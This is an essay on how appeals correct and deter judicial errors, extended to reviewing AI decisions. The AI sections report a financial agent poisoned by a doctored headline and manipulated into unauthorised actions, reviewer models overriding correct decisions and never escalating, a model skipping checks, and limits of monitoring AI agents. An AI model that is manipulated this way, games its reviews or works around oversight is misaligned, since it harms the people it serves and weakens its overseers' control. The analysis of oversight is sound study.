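The usual reason for deferring on facts is that the trial judge watched the witnesses and the appeal judges did not. That reason doesn't apply to statutes, which both courts can read equally well and which should mean the same thing for everybody. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, describe a "paradox of discretion", in which the more scrupulously a court of appeals defers on matters such as a witness's credibility, the more freedom trial judges have to follow their own ideology. For example, a trial judge who wanted a driver to lose would be less likely to be reversed for disbelieving him than for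 misreading a statute. Smith (2014), in *Law, Fact, and the Threat of Reversal From Above*, argues similarly that appeal judges have more freedom in disputes about facts, because the courts above them are less likely to review those.

The appeal judges affirm the result if they agree with it or if the trial judge's error made no difference to it. Otherwise they can reverse it or vacate it (annul it without replacing it). In either case they can also remand the case, which means sending it back with instructions. In the driver's case, they might hold that the statute does cover him and remand for the trial judge to work out what his employer owes him. They can easily check her reading of the statute if she has written it down, which is one reason for requiring judges to write opinions.

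If the appeals judges publish their opinion, it binds every federal trial judge in that circuit, and the next driver should win without an appeal. An unpublished opinion settles only that case, although lawyers may cite it as persuasive. Other circuits can read the statute differently until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict. The Supreme Court takes only 70 to 80 cases a year, so a court of appeals' decision is nearly always final.

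### Why the losing party chooses

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Steven Shavell (1995) argues that it makes sense to rely on losing parties to find judicial errors, even though they have an obvious interest in finding them. They have information about mistakes that the legal system can use at little expense, since the higher court hears only the cases they bring. The driver knows how many hours he worked, and his lawyer can tell whether the judge's reading of the statute was strange. Appealing costs money, and it is a better investment for someone with a good case. Appealed decisions should therefore contain more errors than a random sample of decisions.

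A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let *e* be the share of trial decisions that are wrong. Losing parties appeal a share *a* of the wrong decisions and a share *b* of the right ones. The higher court reverses a share *r* of the wrong decisions it sees and, by mistake, a share *f* of the right ones. The share of decisions still wrong at the end is

e(1 − ar) + (1 − e)bf

The first term is the share of decisions that are wrong and survive because nobody appealed or the appeal failed. The second is the share that were right but that the higher court overturned. Suppose *e* is 10 per cent, *a* 40 per cent, *r* 70 per cent, *b* 10 per cent and *f* 5 per cent. The remaining error is 0.10 × 0.72 + 0.90 × 0.005, or 7.65 per cent.

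Appeal removed almost a quarter of the errors, although the higher court reviewed only 13 per cent of the cases. The table compares this with a court that reviews the same number of cases chosen at random.

| 2,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong | Losing parties choose | Court picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 260 | 260 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 80 | 26 |
| Wrong decisions put right | 56 | about 18 |
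| Right decisions spoiled | 9 | about 12 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 153 | about 194 |

To do as well by random review, the court would have to look at 1,880 of the 2,000 cases.

None of this gain depends on the trial judge caring, and the formula would be the same if a machine had made the first decision.

In the example, 195 of the 260 appeals fail. That is three-quarters, roughly the real American figure given in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell 2010). An appeal system can thus work well even when most appeals fail, but the failures are expensive, and Shavell thinks much of the expense is avoidable. He imagines a full appeal that costs $100,000, counting both parties and the court, and a reversal worth $250,000 to society. An appeal with a 15 per cent chance of success is then worth only $37,500. The court could instead take a preliminary look, at a cost of $20,000,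 and learn whether the chance was really 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

On those numbers, a case with less than about a 23 per cent chance should end at the trial court, one with more than about a 69 per cent chance should go straight to a full appeal, and any case in between should get the preliminary look. Shavell would let the losing party choose between the two kinds of review, since they are the one with an estimate of the chances. He found no legal system that offers this choice. Even with it, self-interest would not produce exactly the right number of appeals, because appellants do not pay the court's costs or, in his model, their opponents' costs.

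Edward Schwartz objected to the 1995 argument in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, Shavell (1996) describes the dispute as essentially about his assumption that appeal judges look only at what happened at trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. If mostly wronged parties appeal, an appeal is some evidence of error. Judges who reasoned that way would reverse more readily, more people with bad cases would then appeal, and an appeal would lose its value as evidence. Shavell did not think the objection damaged his analysis. Appeal judges are supposed to decide on the record, and standards of review that favour the trial judge make them less ready to reverse.

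The formula shows more serious limits to discipline by appeal. Appeal works only if wronged people can afford it, and a driver who is owed $900 probably will not appeal. Somebody must also have a reason to complain. When only one side can appeal, as with people contesting their Social Security benefits, nobody appeals a wrong decision in that side's favour, so *a* is zero for those errors.

Appeal can make a very accurate court less accurate. If the other rates stay the same and trial judges err in fewer than about 1.75 per cent of cases, the higher court introduces more errors than it corrects. This calculation assumes that a decision can be wrong regardless of what the higher court thinks of it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final".

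### Reversal as a threat

Lawyers have long assumed that appeal also prevents errors, because judges dislike being reversed. In Shavell's model, from *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), appeal prevents errors whether or not judges dislike reversal.

Suppose the correct award in a case is $100,000, the judge would like to give $150,000, and an appeal costs each side $10,000. If she awards $150,000, the defendant will pay $10,000 to save $50,000, and the higher court will cut the award to $100,000. If she awards $110,000, an appeal would save the defendant no more than it costs, so he won't appeal. She therefore awards $110,000, and the threat of appeal has reduced her error from $50,000 to $10,000 without anyone paying for an appeal. Random checks could also restrain her, but somebody would have to carry them out.

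Shavell included a personal penalty for reversal in his model and found that its size made no difference, even when it was zero. The judge in the model wants a certain result, and the prospect of appeal limits how much of it she can get. That prospect would not constrain a judge who did not care about the outcome, but such a judge would depart from the law only through ignorance or carelessness.

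Shavell's model also assumes that a judge can predict exactly when someone will appeal and what the higher court will decide. When he relaxes the first assumption, appeals occur and have to be paid for, and the size of the penalty starts to matter. When he relaxes the second, judges aim at the decision they expect from the higher court, which may not be the correct one.

Some direct evidence suggests that fear of reversal is not why judges follow higher courts. Klein and Hume (2003), in *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance*, studied search and seizure cases that US courts of appeals decided between 1961 and 1990. The Supreme Court can reverse a decision only if it agrees to hear the case, and it is much more likely to hear some cases than others. If circuit judges followed the Supreme Court out of fear, they should have followed it more closely in the cases it was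 more likely to hear. They did not, and Klein and Hume conclude that fear cannot explain why lower courts comply so widely. That conclusion may be too broad, because a circuit judge knows that the Supreme Court will almost certainly never review her decision, whereas a trial judge can expect appeals every year.

In *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, Chen and Frankenreiter tested whether trial judges follow new rulings from higher courts. They studied cases that began before a higher court's ruling and ended after it, so nobody could have filed them in response. They also relied on the random assignment of appeal judges, which makes the precedent a region gets partly a matter of luck. Trial judges became 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule as the higher court had. The effect appeared when the ruling was in the same area of law and had decided the merits of the dispute. Reversals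 had no significant effect. This looks like judges learning the law and following it, although a judge who feared reversal would also read new precedents carefully.

### Reversal as a lesson

The best evidence that reversal itself changes a judge's later decisions comes from Norway. Judges who are often reversed differ from other judges in many ways, so simply comparing the two groups would provide little evidence of what reversal does. Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, avoided this problem by using random assignment. Norwegian courts randomly assign criminal cases to trial judges and then randomly assign the appeals to panels, some of which reverse much more readily than others. Two trial judges can hand down similar sentences, and one is reversed only because the appeal went to a panel that reverses more readily. Any difference in how the two judges sentence people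 afterwards is an effect of the reversal.

The judges moved toward the panel's view. They became more likely to send later defendants to prison after a reversal in favour of prison, and less likely after a reversal against it. They moved further when their prior views were weak and when the reversal was a stronger signal.

This pattern is roughly what we would expect from a person learning from evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new information, a judge who has sentenced hundreds of burglars should hardly change her mind because one panel disagreed with her, while a judge who has sentenced five should change hers more. Fear would explain the direction of the change equally well, but it does not obviously explain why judges with firm views would change less, since a reversal is just as unpleasant for a judge who was sure of herself. Fear could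 explain the pattern only if the judges with weak views also tend to have the most to lose, for instance because they are new and hoping for promotion.

Bhuller and Sigstad also found that judges overreacted to reversals, changing their sentencing by more than Bayes' rule would justify. They may have done so out of fear, or because people tend to give too much weight to vivid experiences. Either way, the overreaction is worrying because the study isolates reversals that a different panel would not have made. A judge who overreacts to one of these is partly learning the preferences of the three judges on that panel, and a colleague who drew a different panel may be learning the opposite.

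The Norwegian result is compatible with the American one. Every judge who reads an opinion about what a statute means can learn from it, whether or not it reversed anyone. Whether a particular burglar deserves prison is harder to reduce to a rule, so a judge may learn most about that from how the panel treats her own cases.

### What a reversal costs the judge

If judges do fear reversal, one thing they may fear is extra work. *Is Justice Really Blind?* (Sen 2014) notes that a remanded case comes back with instructions from the higher court, and the judge does not get fewer new cases to make up for it. The consequence researchers have studied most is lost promotion.

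Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026), in *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion*, followed 2,588 federal trial judges from 1930 onward and estimated each one's chance of promotion to a court of appeals in each year. Judges whose reversal rate was one standard deviation above the average had about 15 per cent lower odds of promotion. But the chance of promotion in any year was only 0.64 per cent, so the difference is about one fewer promotion for every thousand years of judging. The odds were eight times as high for judges appointed by a president of the same party as the current one.

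Even that small effect may not come from the reversals, since bad judges presumably have other failings that a president's advisers notice. Davidson and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of reversals with the method used in Norway, which relies on the luck of drawing a harsh panel. They found that reversals were associated with more promotion, not less, but the estimate was not statistically significant. They suggest that presidents penalise reversals that reflect real errors and overlook those due to bad luck. The estimate is weak support for that explanation, because it also rests on only 116 promotions and a measure of luck that predicted reversals only moderately well. When they limited their main analysis to 2001–2012, the years an earlier study had covered, the link between reversals and promotion also disappeared.

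Other research makes promotion look like an even weaker incentive to judge well. Posner reports in *A Winner's Curse?* that the least competent judges on his measures did not get promoted, but neither did the most competent. Some scholars read a high reversal rate as a sign of boldness, and a judge who cares about her reputation may not mind an occasional reversal. If an American trial judge worries about being reversed, it is probably not because of her career.

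### When the reviewers are the problem

Correction and learning both assume that higher courts reverse decisions because something is wrong with them. Cohen and Dehejia tested this assumption in *Judges Judging Judges* (2024, revised March 2026), using more than 400,000 federal appeals from 1985 to 2020. Courts assign panels more or less at random, so panels of different political make-up should see similar cases and, if that assumption holds, reverse them equally often.

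A trial judge's chance of being reversed depends partly on who hears the appeal. In published cases after 2000, panels of three Republican appointees reversed about 39 per cent of the decisions of Republican-appointed trial judges, while panels of three Democratic appointees reversed about 48 per cent of them. Most of that gap reflects what the appeal judges think of the decisions, whoever made them. A smaller part depends on the party of the president who appointed the trial judge. All-Democratic panels reversed Republican appointees about 1.6 percentage points more often than Democratic ones, and all-Republican panels reversed Democratic appointees about 1.3 points more often than Republican ones.

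This favouritism became significant only after 2000, but judges appointed before then also show it, so new appointments cannot fully explain it. Cohen and Dehejia find it mostly in ideological cases and attribute it more to differences in judicial philosophy than to party loyalty. In the earlier, November 2025 version of *Judges Judging Judges*, they found it equally strong in non-ideological cases and drew nearly the opposite conclusion, so the reason for the favouritism is less well established than its existence.

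A judge's race may matter more. Sen compared about 1,500 federal trial judges and found that courts of appeals reversed Black judges up to ten percentage points more often than similar white judges. Over twelve years, this amounted to about 2,800 extra reversals. The gap persisted after she controlled for the judges' education, experience and professional ratings. It was no wider before conservative panels, though it should have been if the cause were Black judges being more liberal. Civil rights cases did not explain it either. Unconscious bias among the appeal judges is therefore probably part of the explanation, though Sen accepts that the evidence for it is circumstantial. Epstein, Landes and Posner, using other data, found no link between a trial judge's minority status and reversal.

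The 2025 version of Cohen and Dehejia's paper also finds that panels made up mostly of minority judges were ten percentage points less likely to reverse minority trial judges. White panels may be too hard on these judges, or minority panels may be too easy on them. Either way, a judge who is reversed because she is a minority learns the wrong lesson from it, and if she is like the Norwegian judges, she will give that lesson too much weight.

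Reviewers can also be too lenient with people they know. In England, High Court judges sometimes sit in the Court of Appeal alongside the judges who review their work. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and Clare Leaver studied the timing of these sittings in *Bias in Open Peer-Review* (2015) and found that reviewers upheld decisions about 30 percentage points more often when they were soon to work with the judge who had made them. It is awkward to overrule a colleague and then sit beside her. The bias is much larger than the partisan favouritism in America, and probably easier to fix, since the court's schedulers could keep such pairs apart.

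A milder version may exist in the United States. *Prior District Court Service Boosts Appellate Judges’ Propensity to Affirm*, an April 2026 conference paper covering 94,000 criminal appeals, reports that appeal judges who used to be trial judges affirm more often. They may sympathise too much with their old colleagues, or they may know better than other appeal judges which trial errors do no harm.

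Adding reviewers does not necessarily improve review. Halberstam found that larger panels on American state high courts reverse more often than smaller ones, and he suspects that the larger panels make worse decisions. When nine judges share a case, each has less reason to read the record closely.

### Leaving it to the court above

Appeal may also change how hard the trial judge works. Feess and Sarel compare her to someone typing with auto-correct on, who may well take less care over spelling. But they add that the typist's care might also make the auto-correct more accurate. Similarly, a trial judge who sets out the evidence fully makes her own mistakes easier for the higher court to find.

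Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2017) use a formal model to show that a right of appeal does not always make decisions more accurate, because it also affects the trial judge's effort and would-be offenders. The outcome depends partly on whether the judge cares more about legal errors or about her reputation. A judge who cares only that each case ends correctly can reasonably leave some of the work to the higher court, while one who cares about her reputation has more reason to get the decision right herself, because a reversal would embarrass her.

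There is little evidence from real courts. Berlemann and Christmann (2016), in *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?*, used the case files of a German trial court to show that easily observed features of a case predict whether someone will appeal. The judges' effort varied with the predicted chance of appeal, even between cases of similar complexity. This undermines appeal as a check on bad decisions, which works best when a bad decision is the most likely cause of an appeal. A judge who can tell from the start which litigants will appeal can take less care with the other cases.

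In *Reviewing Fast or Slow*, Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni (2025) model a higher court that can reverse summarily, without full written arguments or a hearing. This power makes review faster and less laborious, and it makes lower courts more obedient, but it can still distort their decisions. When the higher court is unsure of a lower court's aims, the threat of summary reversal can affect even a lower court that shares the higher court's aims.

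Nobody has measured how much less effort trial judges make because a higher court can correct their mistakes. In the worked example, if that drop in effort raised their error rate from 10 per cent to a little over 13, the extra mistakes would cancel the whole benefit of appeal.

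## Appeal and review for AI decisions

Appeals can also correct decisions made by AI systems, since the higher tribunal could have helped the woman with money in trust for her grandson just as well if a machine had refused her claim. Appeal courts already correct some mistakes of this kind. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer's filing cited court decisions that did not exist, an error now familiar from chatbots. The trial court relied on those citations in its order, and an appeal court vacated the order.

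Correction works only if the damage can be reversed. A court can order an agency to pay an overdue benefit, but nobody can recall a confidential file that an AI agent has emailed to a stranger. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, points out that an agent may finish acting before anyone can review its actions. It calls for people to authorise agents' actions in advance, and for operators to be able to interrupt an agent and undo what it has done.

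### Making a reversal count

Unlike a judge who has read the opinion reversing her, a deployed language model normally can't remember the correction in later cases, because its weights don't change after training. It will probably make the same mistake in the next claim about trust money unless its operator stores the ruling where the system will retrieve it, changes the system's instructions or retrains the model.

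Storing the ruling comes closest to what courts do. The operator saves the reviewer's decision and reasons in a database, which the system searches for similar cases before deciding a new one. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the operator can delete it, but by then it may have influenced many decisions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented trading agent. On Day 1 the agent reads a doctored headline and stores the belief that a company's outlook is good. It buys shares on Days 3 and 5, and nobody investigates until it loses money on Day 9. To repair the damage, a reviewer has to find both purchases and leave alone an unrelated bond trade from Day 4. Ren and colleagues found no trading agent whose designers had recorded which decisions relied on which stored belief. Lawyers can trace the effects of a bad precedent because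 judges cite the precedents they follow, and an AI system would need an equivalent record.

Changing the instructions is quicker, since the operator only has to add a sentence such as "do not count money held in trust for someone else", but the model may not follow it. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which attackers tried 36 times to get a financial agent to do something unauthorised. The agent complied with all 36 attempts when it had no rules, and with 20 when its prompt contained them. When separate software had to approve each action, none of the attempts succeeded, and the software still allowed all eight legitimate requests. A reviewer's ruling that amounts to a simple rule, such as a spending limit, is safer to enforce outside the model. It is harder to write code that determines whether a particular bank account is held in trust.

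Retraining changes the model itself, but imprecisely, and operators often cannot do it because another company owns the model. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that a hospital or benefits agency has no authority over its model's supplier beyond its contract, regulatory requirements and the option to switch suppliers. The supplier may also update the model without notice, so a system that followed a ruling in March may be running on a different model in April. An operator who wants the system to keep following the ruling has to test it again after every update.

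Whichever method the operator uses, one change can reach every copy of the system. This is a great advantage when the reversal is right, because an agency can correct its whole system overnight, while a court of appeals has to wait for hundreds of judges to read its opinion. But a mistaken reversal spreads just as fast. If the system decides 1,000 claims involving trusts each month and a reviewer wrongly rules that trust money counts as savings, all 1,000 of the next month's decisions could repeat the mistake.

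The Norwegian judges who overreacted to reversals did so separately, whereas a change to a single model that decides every claim could affect all later decisions. When American circuits disagree about a statute, the Supreme Court can tell from the conflict that one of them may be wrong, but a single model leaves no such conflict to notice. An operator can reduce the risk of overcorrecting by running the changed system on a batch of old claims before releasing it and checking which decisions differ.

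Public agencies may need a legal check as well. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a test for when updating an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies. Above that threshold, the agency would have to go through a new legal process, as it would if it had rewritten the rule on paper. That would slow down good corrections too, so it matters a great deal where the threshold is set. Caputo would also have courts check whether an agency has audited its AI system to a set standard, which is closer to reviewing the system than to hearing an appeal from one of its decisions.

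### What a reviewer model may overrule

Many operators use a reviewer model, an AI model that checks another model's decisions, to review each decision before it takes effect rather than waiting for a complaint. The reviewer can make decisions worse as well as better, and how often it makes them worse depends partly on what it has the power to change.

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested this with two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. In each of 96 "spatial" tasks, a decision maker had to choose one of seven policies on behalf of seven fictional people. Its first duty was to reject any policy too far from what one protected person wanted, and its second was to choose, from the remaining policies, the one closest overall to what all seven wanted.

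A proposal could therefore be correct, violate the protected person's limit, or comply with the limit without being the best choice. Ali wrote a proposal of each type for every task and asked the models to review them, which gave 288 reviews per model.

He then applied two rules to the same reviews. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation became the final decision as long as the software could read it. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation counted only if the reviewer produced a record showing that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not. Software checked the record against the facts of the task. Because the reviews were identical, any difference in the results came from the different powers the rules gave the reviewer.

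Broad override is like an appeal court deciding a question of law afresh. The gate is like a very strict standard of review, under which a judge could reverse a decision that broke the rules but not one that was merely second best.

Ali compares the two with a short formula:

Δ = Σ π_s δ_s

The state of the proposal is *s*, and π_s is the share of proposals in that state. δ_s is the percentage of those cases that end with the best choice under the gate, minus the percentage that do so under broad override. The overall effect of using the gate, Δ, is the sum of π_s × δ_s across all states. If Δ is positive, the gate leads to the best choice more often than broad override does.

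Ali repeated the test with 96 "portfolio" tasks, in which the decision maker chose a package of public projects. The package had to stay within a budget and serve enough people from a protected group, and the best choice was the one with the largest public benefit. The table gives δ_s in percentage points.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals | Violations | Compliant but not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
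| Spatial | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

In the spatial tasks, each reviewer with broad override replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals (89 per cent) with worse ones. In the worked example of the appeal formula, the higher court wrongly reversed only 5 per cent of correct decisions. The gate protected all 96 proposals, because a correct proposal breaks no limit and the reviewer therefore has no violation to prove. For the same reason, the gate can never improve a proposal that complies with the limits but isn't the best available. These effects follow from the gate's design, so only their sizes are empirical findings, and the sizes varied a lot.

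In the portfolio tasks, the reviewers were far better at improving second-best proposals, so the gate cost much more. Whether it was still worth having depends on how often the first decision maker is right. Leave violations aside, and let π be the share of the remaining proposals that are correct. For Qwen, the gate gains 59.4 points on that share and loses 51.0 on the rest, so the two rules are equally good when

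59.4π = 51.0(1 − π)

which gives π = 51.0/(51.0 + 59.4), or 46.2 per cent. For Mistral the figure is 87.5/(87.5 + 40.6), or 68.3 per cent. If the first decision maker is right more often than that, the reviewer should have narrow powers. In the spatial tasks, where the reviewers hardly ever improved anything, the break-even shares were only 2.3 and 6.6 per cent.

In these figures, a missed improvement counts as much as a spoiled decision. An operator who cares mainly about avoiding violations might choose the gate even when Δ is negative. In both sets of tasks, final decisions complied with the limits more often under the gate.

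When Ali let the models write their own proposals for the spatial tasks, Qwen got 8 of 96 right and Mistral got 4. With broad override, Qwen's reviewer fixed two wrong proposals but spoiled seven of the eight right ones, which was worse than no review. Mistral's reviewer spoiled all four right proposals but fixed six wrong ones, for a net gain of two, so a bad reviewer can still help a decision maker who is nearly always wrong.

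The models may have spoiled proposals because Ali's request for a recommendation every time prompted them to change something. To test this, he ran 144 more reviews per model, with explicit options to keep the proposal, replace it, or escalate the case if unsure. Qwen now kept all 48 correct proposals, but also all 48 second-best ones and 19 of the 48 violations. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated any case, so neither would have helped an operator who relied on it to flag when a person should take over.

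Both models were small and far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the tasks were synthetic, each with seven options and an answer a computer could calculate. Nobody should expect a leading model to spoil 89 per cent of correct decisions, but Ali's formula does not depend on that number. An operator can estimate the shares and effects for its own system. It needs separate estimates for right and wrong decisions, because a reviewer's overall accuracy does not show how many right decisions it spoils.

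### A second reviewer that agrees with the first

Stronger models do better when there is a record to check. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called RI-Bench and reports results for eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models played three senior roles: a judge ruling on a case, a chair deciding whether to accept a scientific paper, and a parliamentary committee chair reporting what witnesses had said.

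For the court test, Xie and colleagues took 120 real US Supreme Court cases and changed one side's argument to include a false procedural fact, usually about what the lower court had decided. The models also received the correct case record. They repeated the error as fact in only 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9 per cent. The true rate may be lower, because human annotators checked 15 of the rulings flagged as repeating the error and confirmed only 5. But the models may have remembered some of the cases from training, and a false fact is easier to catch than a bad legal argument.

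Most of the rulings avoided the error without pointing it out. The models corrected it openly in 9 per cent of rulings with a basic prompt and in 25 per cent with a prompt that spelled out a judge's duties. A ruling that does not mention an error may still reach the right result, but whoever made the error learns nothing from the ruling.

The models did worse when they had to weigh opinions. In the peer-review test, three vague reviews argued against a real conference's decision on a paper, and one detailed review argued for it. One agent, the area chair, read the paper and reviews and made a recommendation. A second agent, the program chair, received the same material along with the recommendation and made the final decision. With the basic prompt, the program chair sided with the vague majority in 48 per cent of these adversarial cases. Models that saw only the paper went against the conference's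 decision 31 per cent of the time, so the reviews probably caused a good part of this, but not all.

Adding a second tier of review changed hardly any decisions when Xie and colleagues tested it. The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases, and still agreed in 891 of 939 after they told it to decide independently and to override a recommendation that merely counted votes. The final decision then followed the vague majority less often, 28 per cent of the time, but almost all of that improvement must have come from the area chair, who had also received new instructions.

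This does not prove that AI appeals are useless, because the program chair was not really hearing an appeal. Nobody had told it what was wrong with the recommendation, whereas in court the losing party's lawyer would have done so.

### Robodebt and the losses that taught nothing

Even a good argument from the losing party may help nobody else. Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to find supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only her annual income, so the software divided it evenly among the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then earned nothing and lived on benefits for six months. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so the government demanded money back. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000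 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

People could challenge these debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled against averaging for the first time, and many similar rulings followed. The minister Bill Shorten put the total at 424, according to *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a parliamentary transcript from the Department of Social Services. The Canberra Times reported that another 114 decisions accepted averaging. The government did not appeal against any of its 424 losses or change its method. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, found that the department running the scheme "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

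The tribunal's structure made this easy. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions, whereas the second tier usually published its own. If the department had appealed, the public would have found out how often it was losing. By accepting each loss, the department corrected one person's debt and kept the pattern hidden. The tribunal was making about 13,000 decisions a year, and even Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of the department's internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

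The scheme ended in mid-2020, more than three years after Carney's ruling and only after the Federal Court had found it unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) counted the tribunal among the checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not.

Robodebt's software did ordinary arithmetic, so officials could have stopped averaging at any time without the difficulty of teaching a language model. Reversals corrected individual debts, but the people who controlled the software did not want to learn from them, and nobody outside could see enough to force them to. An operator of a far more sophisticated system could ignore its reviewers in the same way.

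To address this, the commission recommended that the tribunal publish significant welfare decisions and that officials have a system for spotting cases that raise wider legal questions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. In *Learning from merits review*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, now tells every agency subject to tribunal review to learn from the cases it loses. But in March, Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of Parliament, was still calling for a law to govern how the public service uses automated decisions, in her response to an anti-corruption report on Robodebt.

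### Few appeals, many reversals

An appeal system can also fail because hardly anyone uses it. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. Nearly all of them require doctors to get permission before providing certain expensive treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million of these requests. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

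That works out at about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so we can't assume that 80 per cent of the unappealed refusals were also mistakes. But if even one in eight was, those mistakes would outnumber the ones that appeals corrected.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) provides the newest figures, which cover 2025. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests and overturned 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. The new figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so they do not necessarily mean that appeals have become less successful since 2024.

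Insurers use AI to help review requests, but not all of these refusals were automated, and the published figures do not separate AI decisions from staff decisions. A reversal also does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake, since a doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. An American court of appeals would not accept the late document, so a reversal there is better evidence of an error.

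Still, insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of appealed refusals in every year from 2019 to 2024. If they had been learning from their reversals, the rate might have fallen, although it could have stayed high anyway if people with weak cases had stopped appealing. Insurers have a reason not to learn, because they save money on every refusal that nobody appeals.

Insurers may respond better to outside review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplace have no such automatic review, and their insurers overturned only 47 and 43 per cent of appealed refusals, respectively, in 2025. Government inspectors cited by KFF have suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers consider appeals more carefully.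 If so, this is deterrence, or something close to it, and it affects the company whether a person or an AI system produced the refusal. An automatic second appeal also helps patients who are too ill or too discouraged to file one themselves.

### People who approve everything

Many operators have a person review an AI system's decisions before they become final, and the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The reviewer can correct any decision she disagrees with, but if she approves everything, the review has no benefit. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this ceremonial review, and found that researchers have rarely measured how often reviewers override AI systems in actual use.

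Volume is one cause. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies supervise the agents that do much of their own research. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Elsewhere, a reviewer may have to get through so many outputs that she can only approve them without checking or hand the job to another AI system. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) adds that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewer; she cannot correct a decision that the software never sends her.

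Reviewers also lose the habit of disagreeing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop reading what they are approving. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, and they get worse at a task when software usually does it for them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that, because developers commonly train models on human feedback, a careless approval could teach a later model that a bad decision was a good one.

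The simplest way to detect ceremonial review is to compare how often the reviewer overrides the system with how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it, whatever the official procedure says. An override rate close to the error rate is much weaker evidence that the review is real. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer who overrode 40 decisions at random would match the system's error rate, but she would correct only one or two errors and reverse about 38 correct decisions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the quality of overrides and at whether reviewers could change the outcome.

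Random audits provide some of the missing information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rechecking a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system. Random checking finds fewer errors per case than appeals do, but it can find errors that nobody has a reason to appeal, such as a benefit awarded to someone who doesn't qualify. It also gives the operator an estimate of the system's error rate, which is needed to interpret the override rate.

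*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with the system, so that approving is no longer the easy option, and to record their own judgment before they see the system's. The program chair in RI-Bench might have disagreed more often if it had decided on the paper before reading the recommendation, though Xie and colleagues did not test this.

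An operator can also plant cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. These tests may work partly by deterrence, because a person who knows that some of her cases are tests has a reason to read all of them. A reviewer model may not be deterred in this way, but planted errors can still show how well it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs, some with one wrong figure. When it could look up only one line of a company's accounts, it caught a third of the errors. With nine lookups it caught them all, so it missed errors only in lines it had not checked. In one version of the test, it checked every line in only 54 per cent of cases, although checking would take 27 minutes and skipping the check would lose an expected 30 minutes.

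Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws to test the people who review AI agents at the leading AI companies. None of those companies has published the results of such a test.

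## How writing reasons disciplines judges

Requiring a reviewer to write down why she agrees with an AI system, instead of just clicking "approve", borrows a rule that courts have long applied to judges. Civil law countries such as Germany, whose law rests mainly on codes, require written reasons for most judicial decisions. American judges write formal reasons for only a small proportion of their decisions, as Liu (2016) notes in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, and juries give none.

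### What a written reason does

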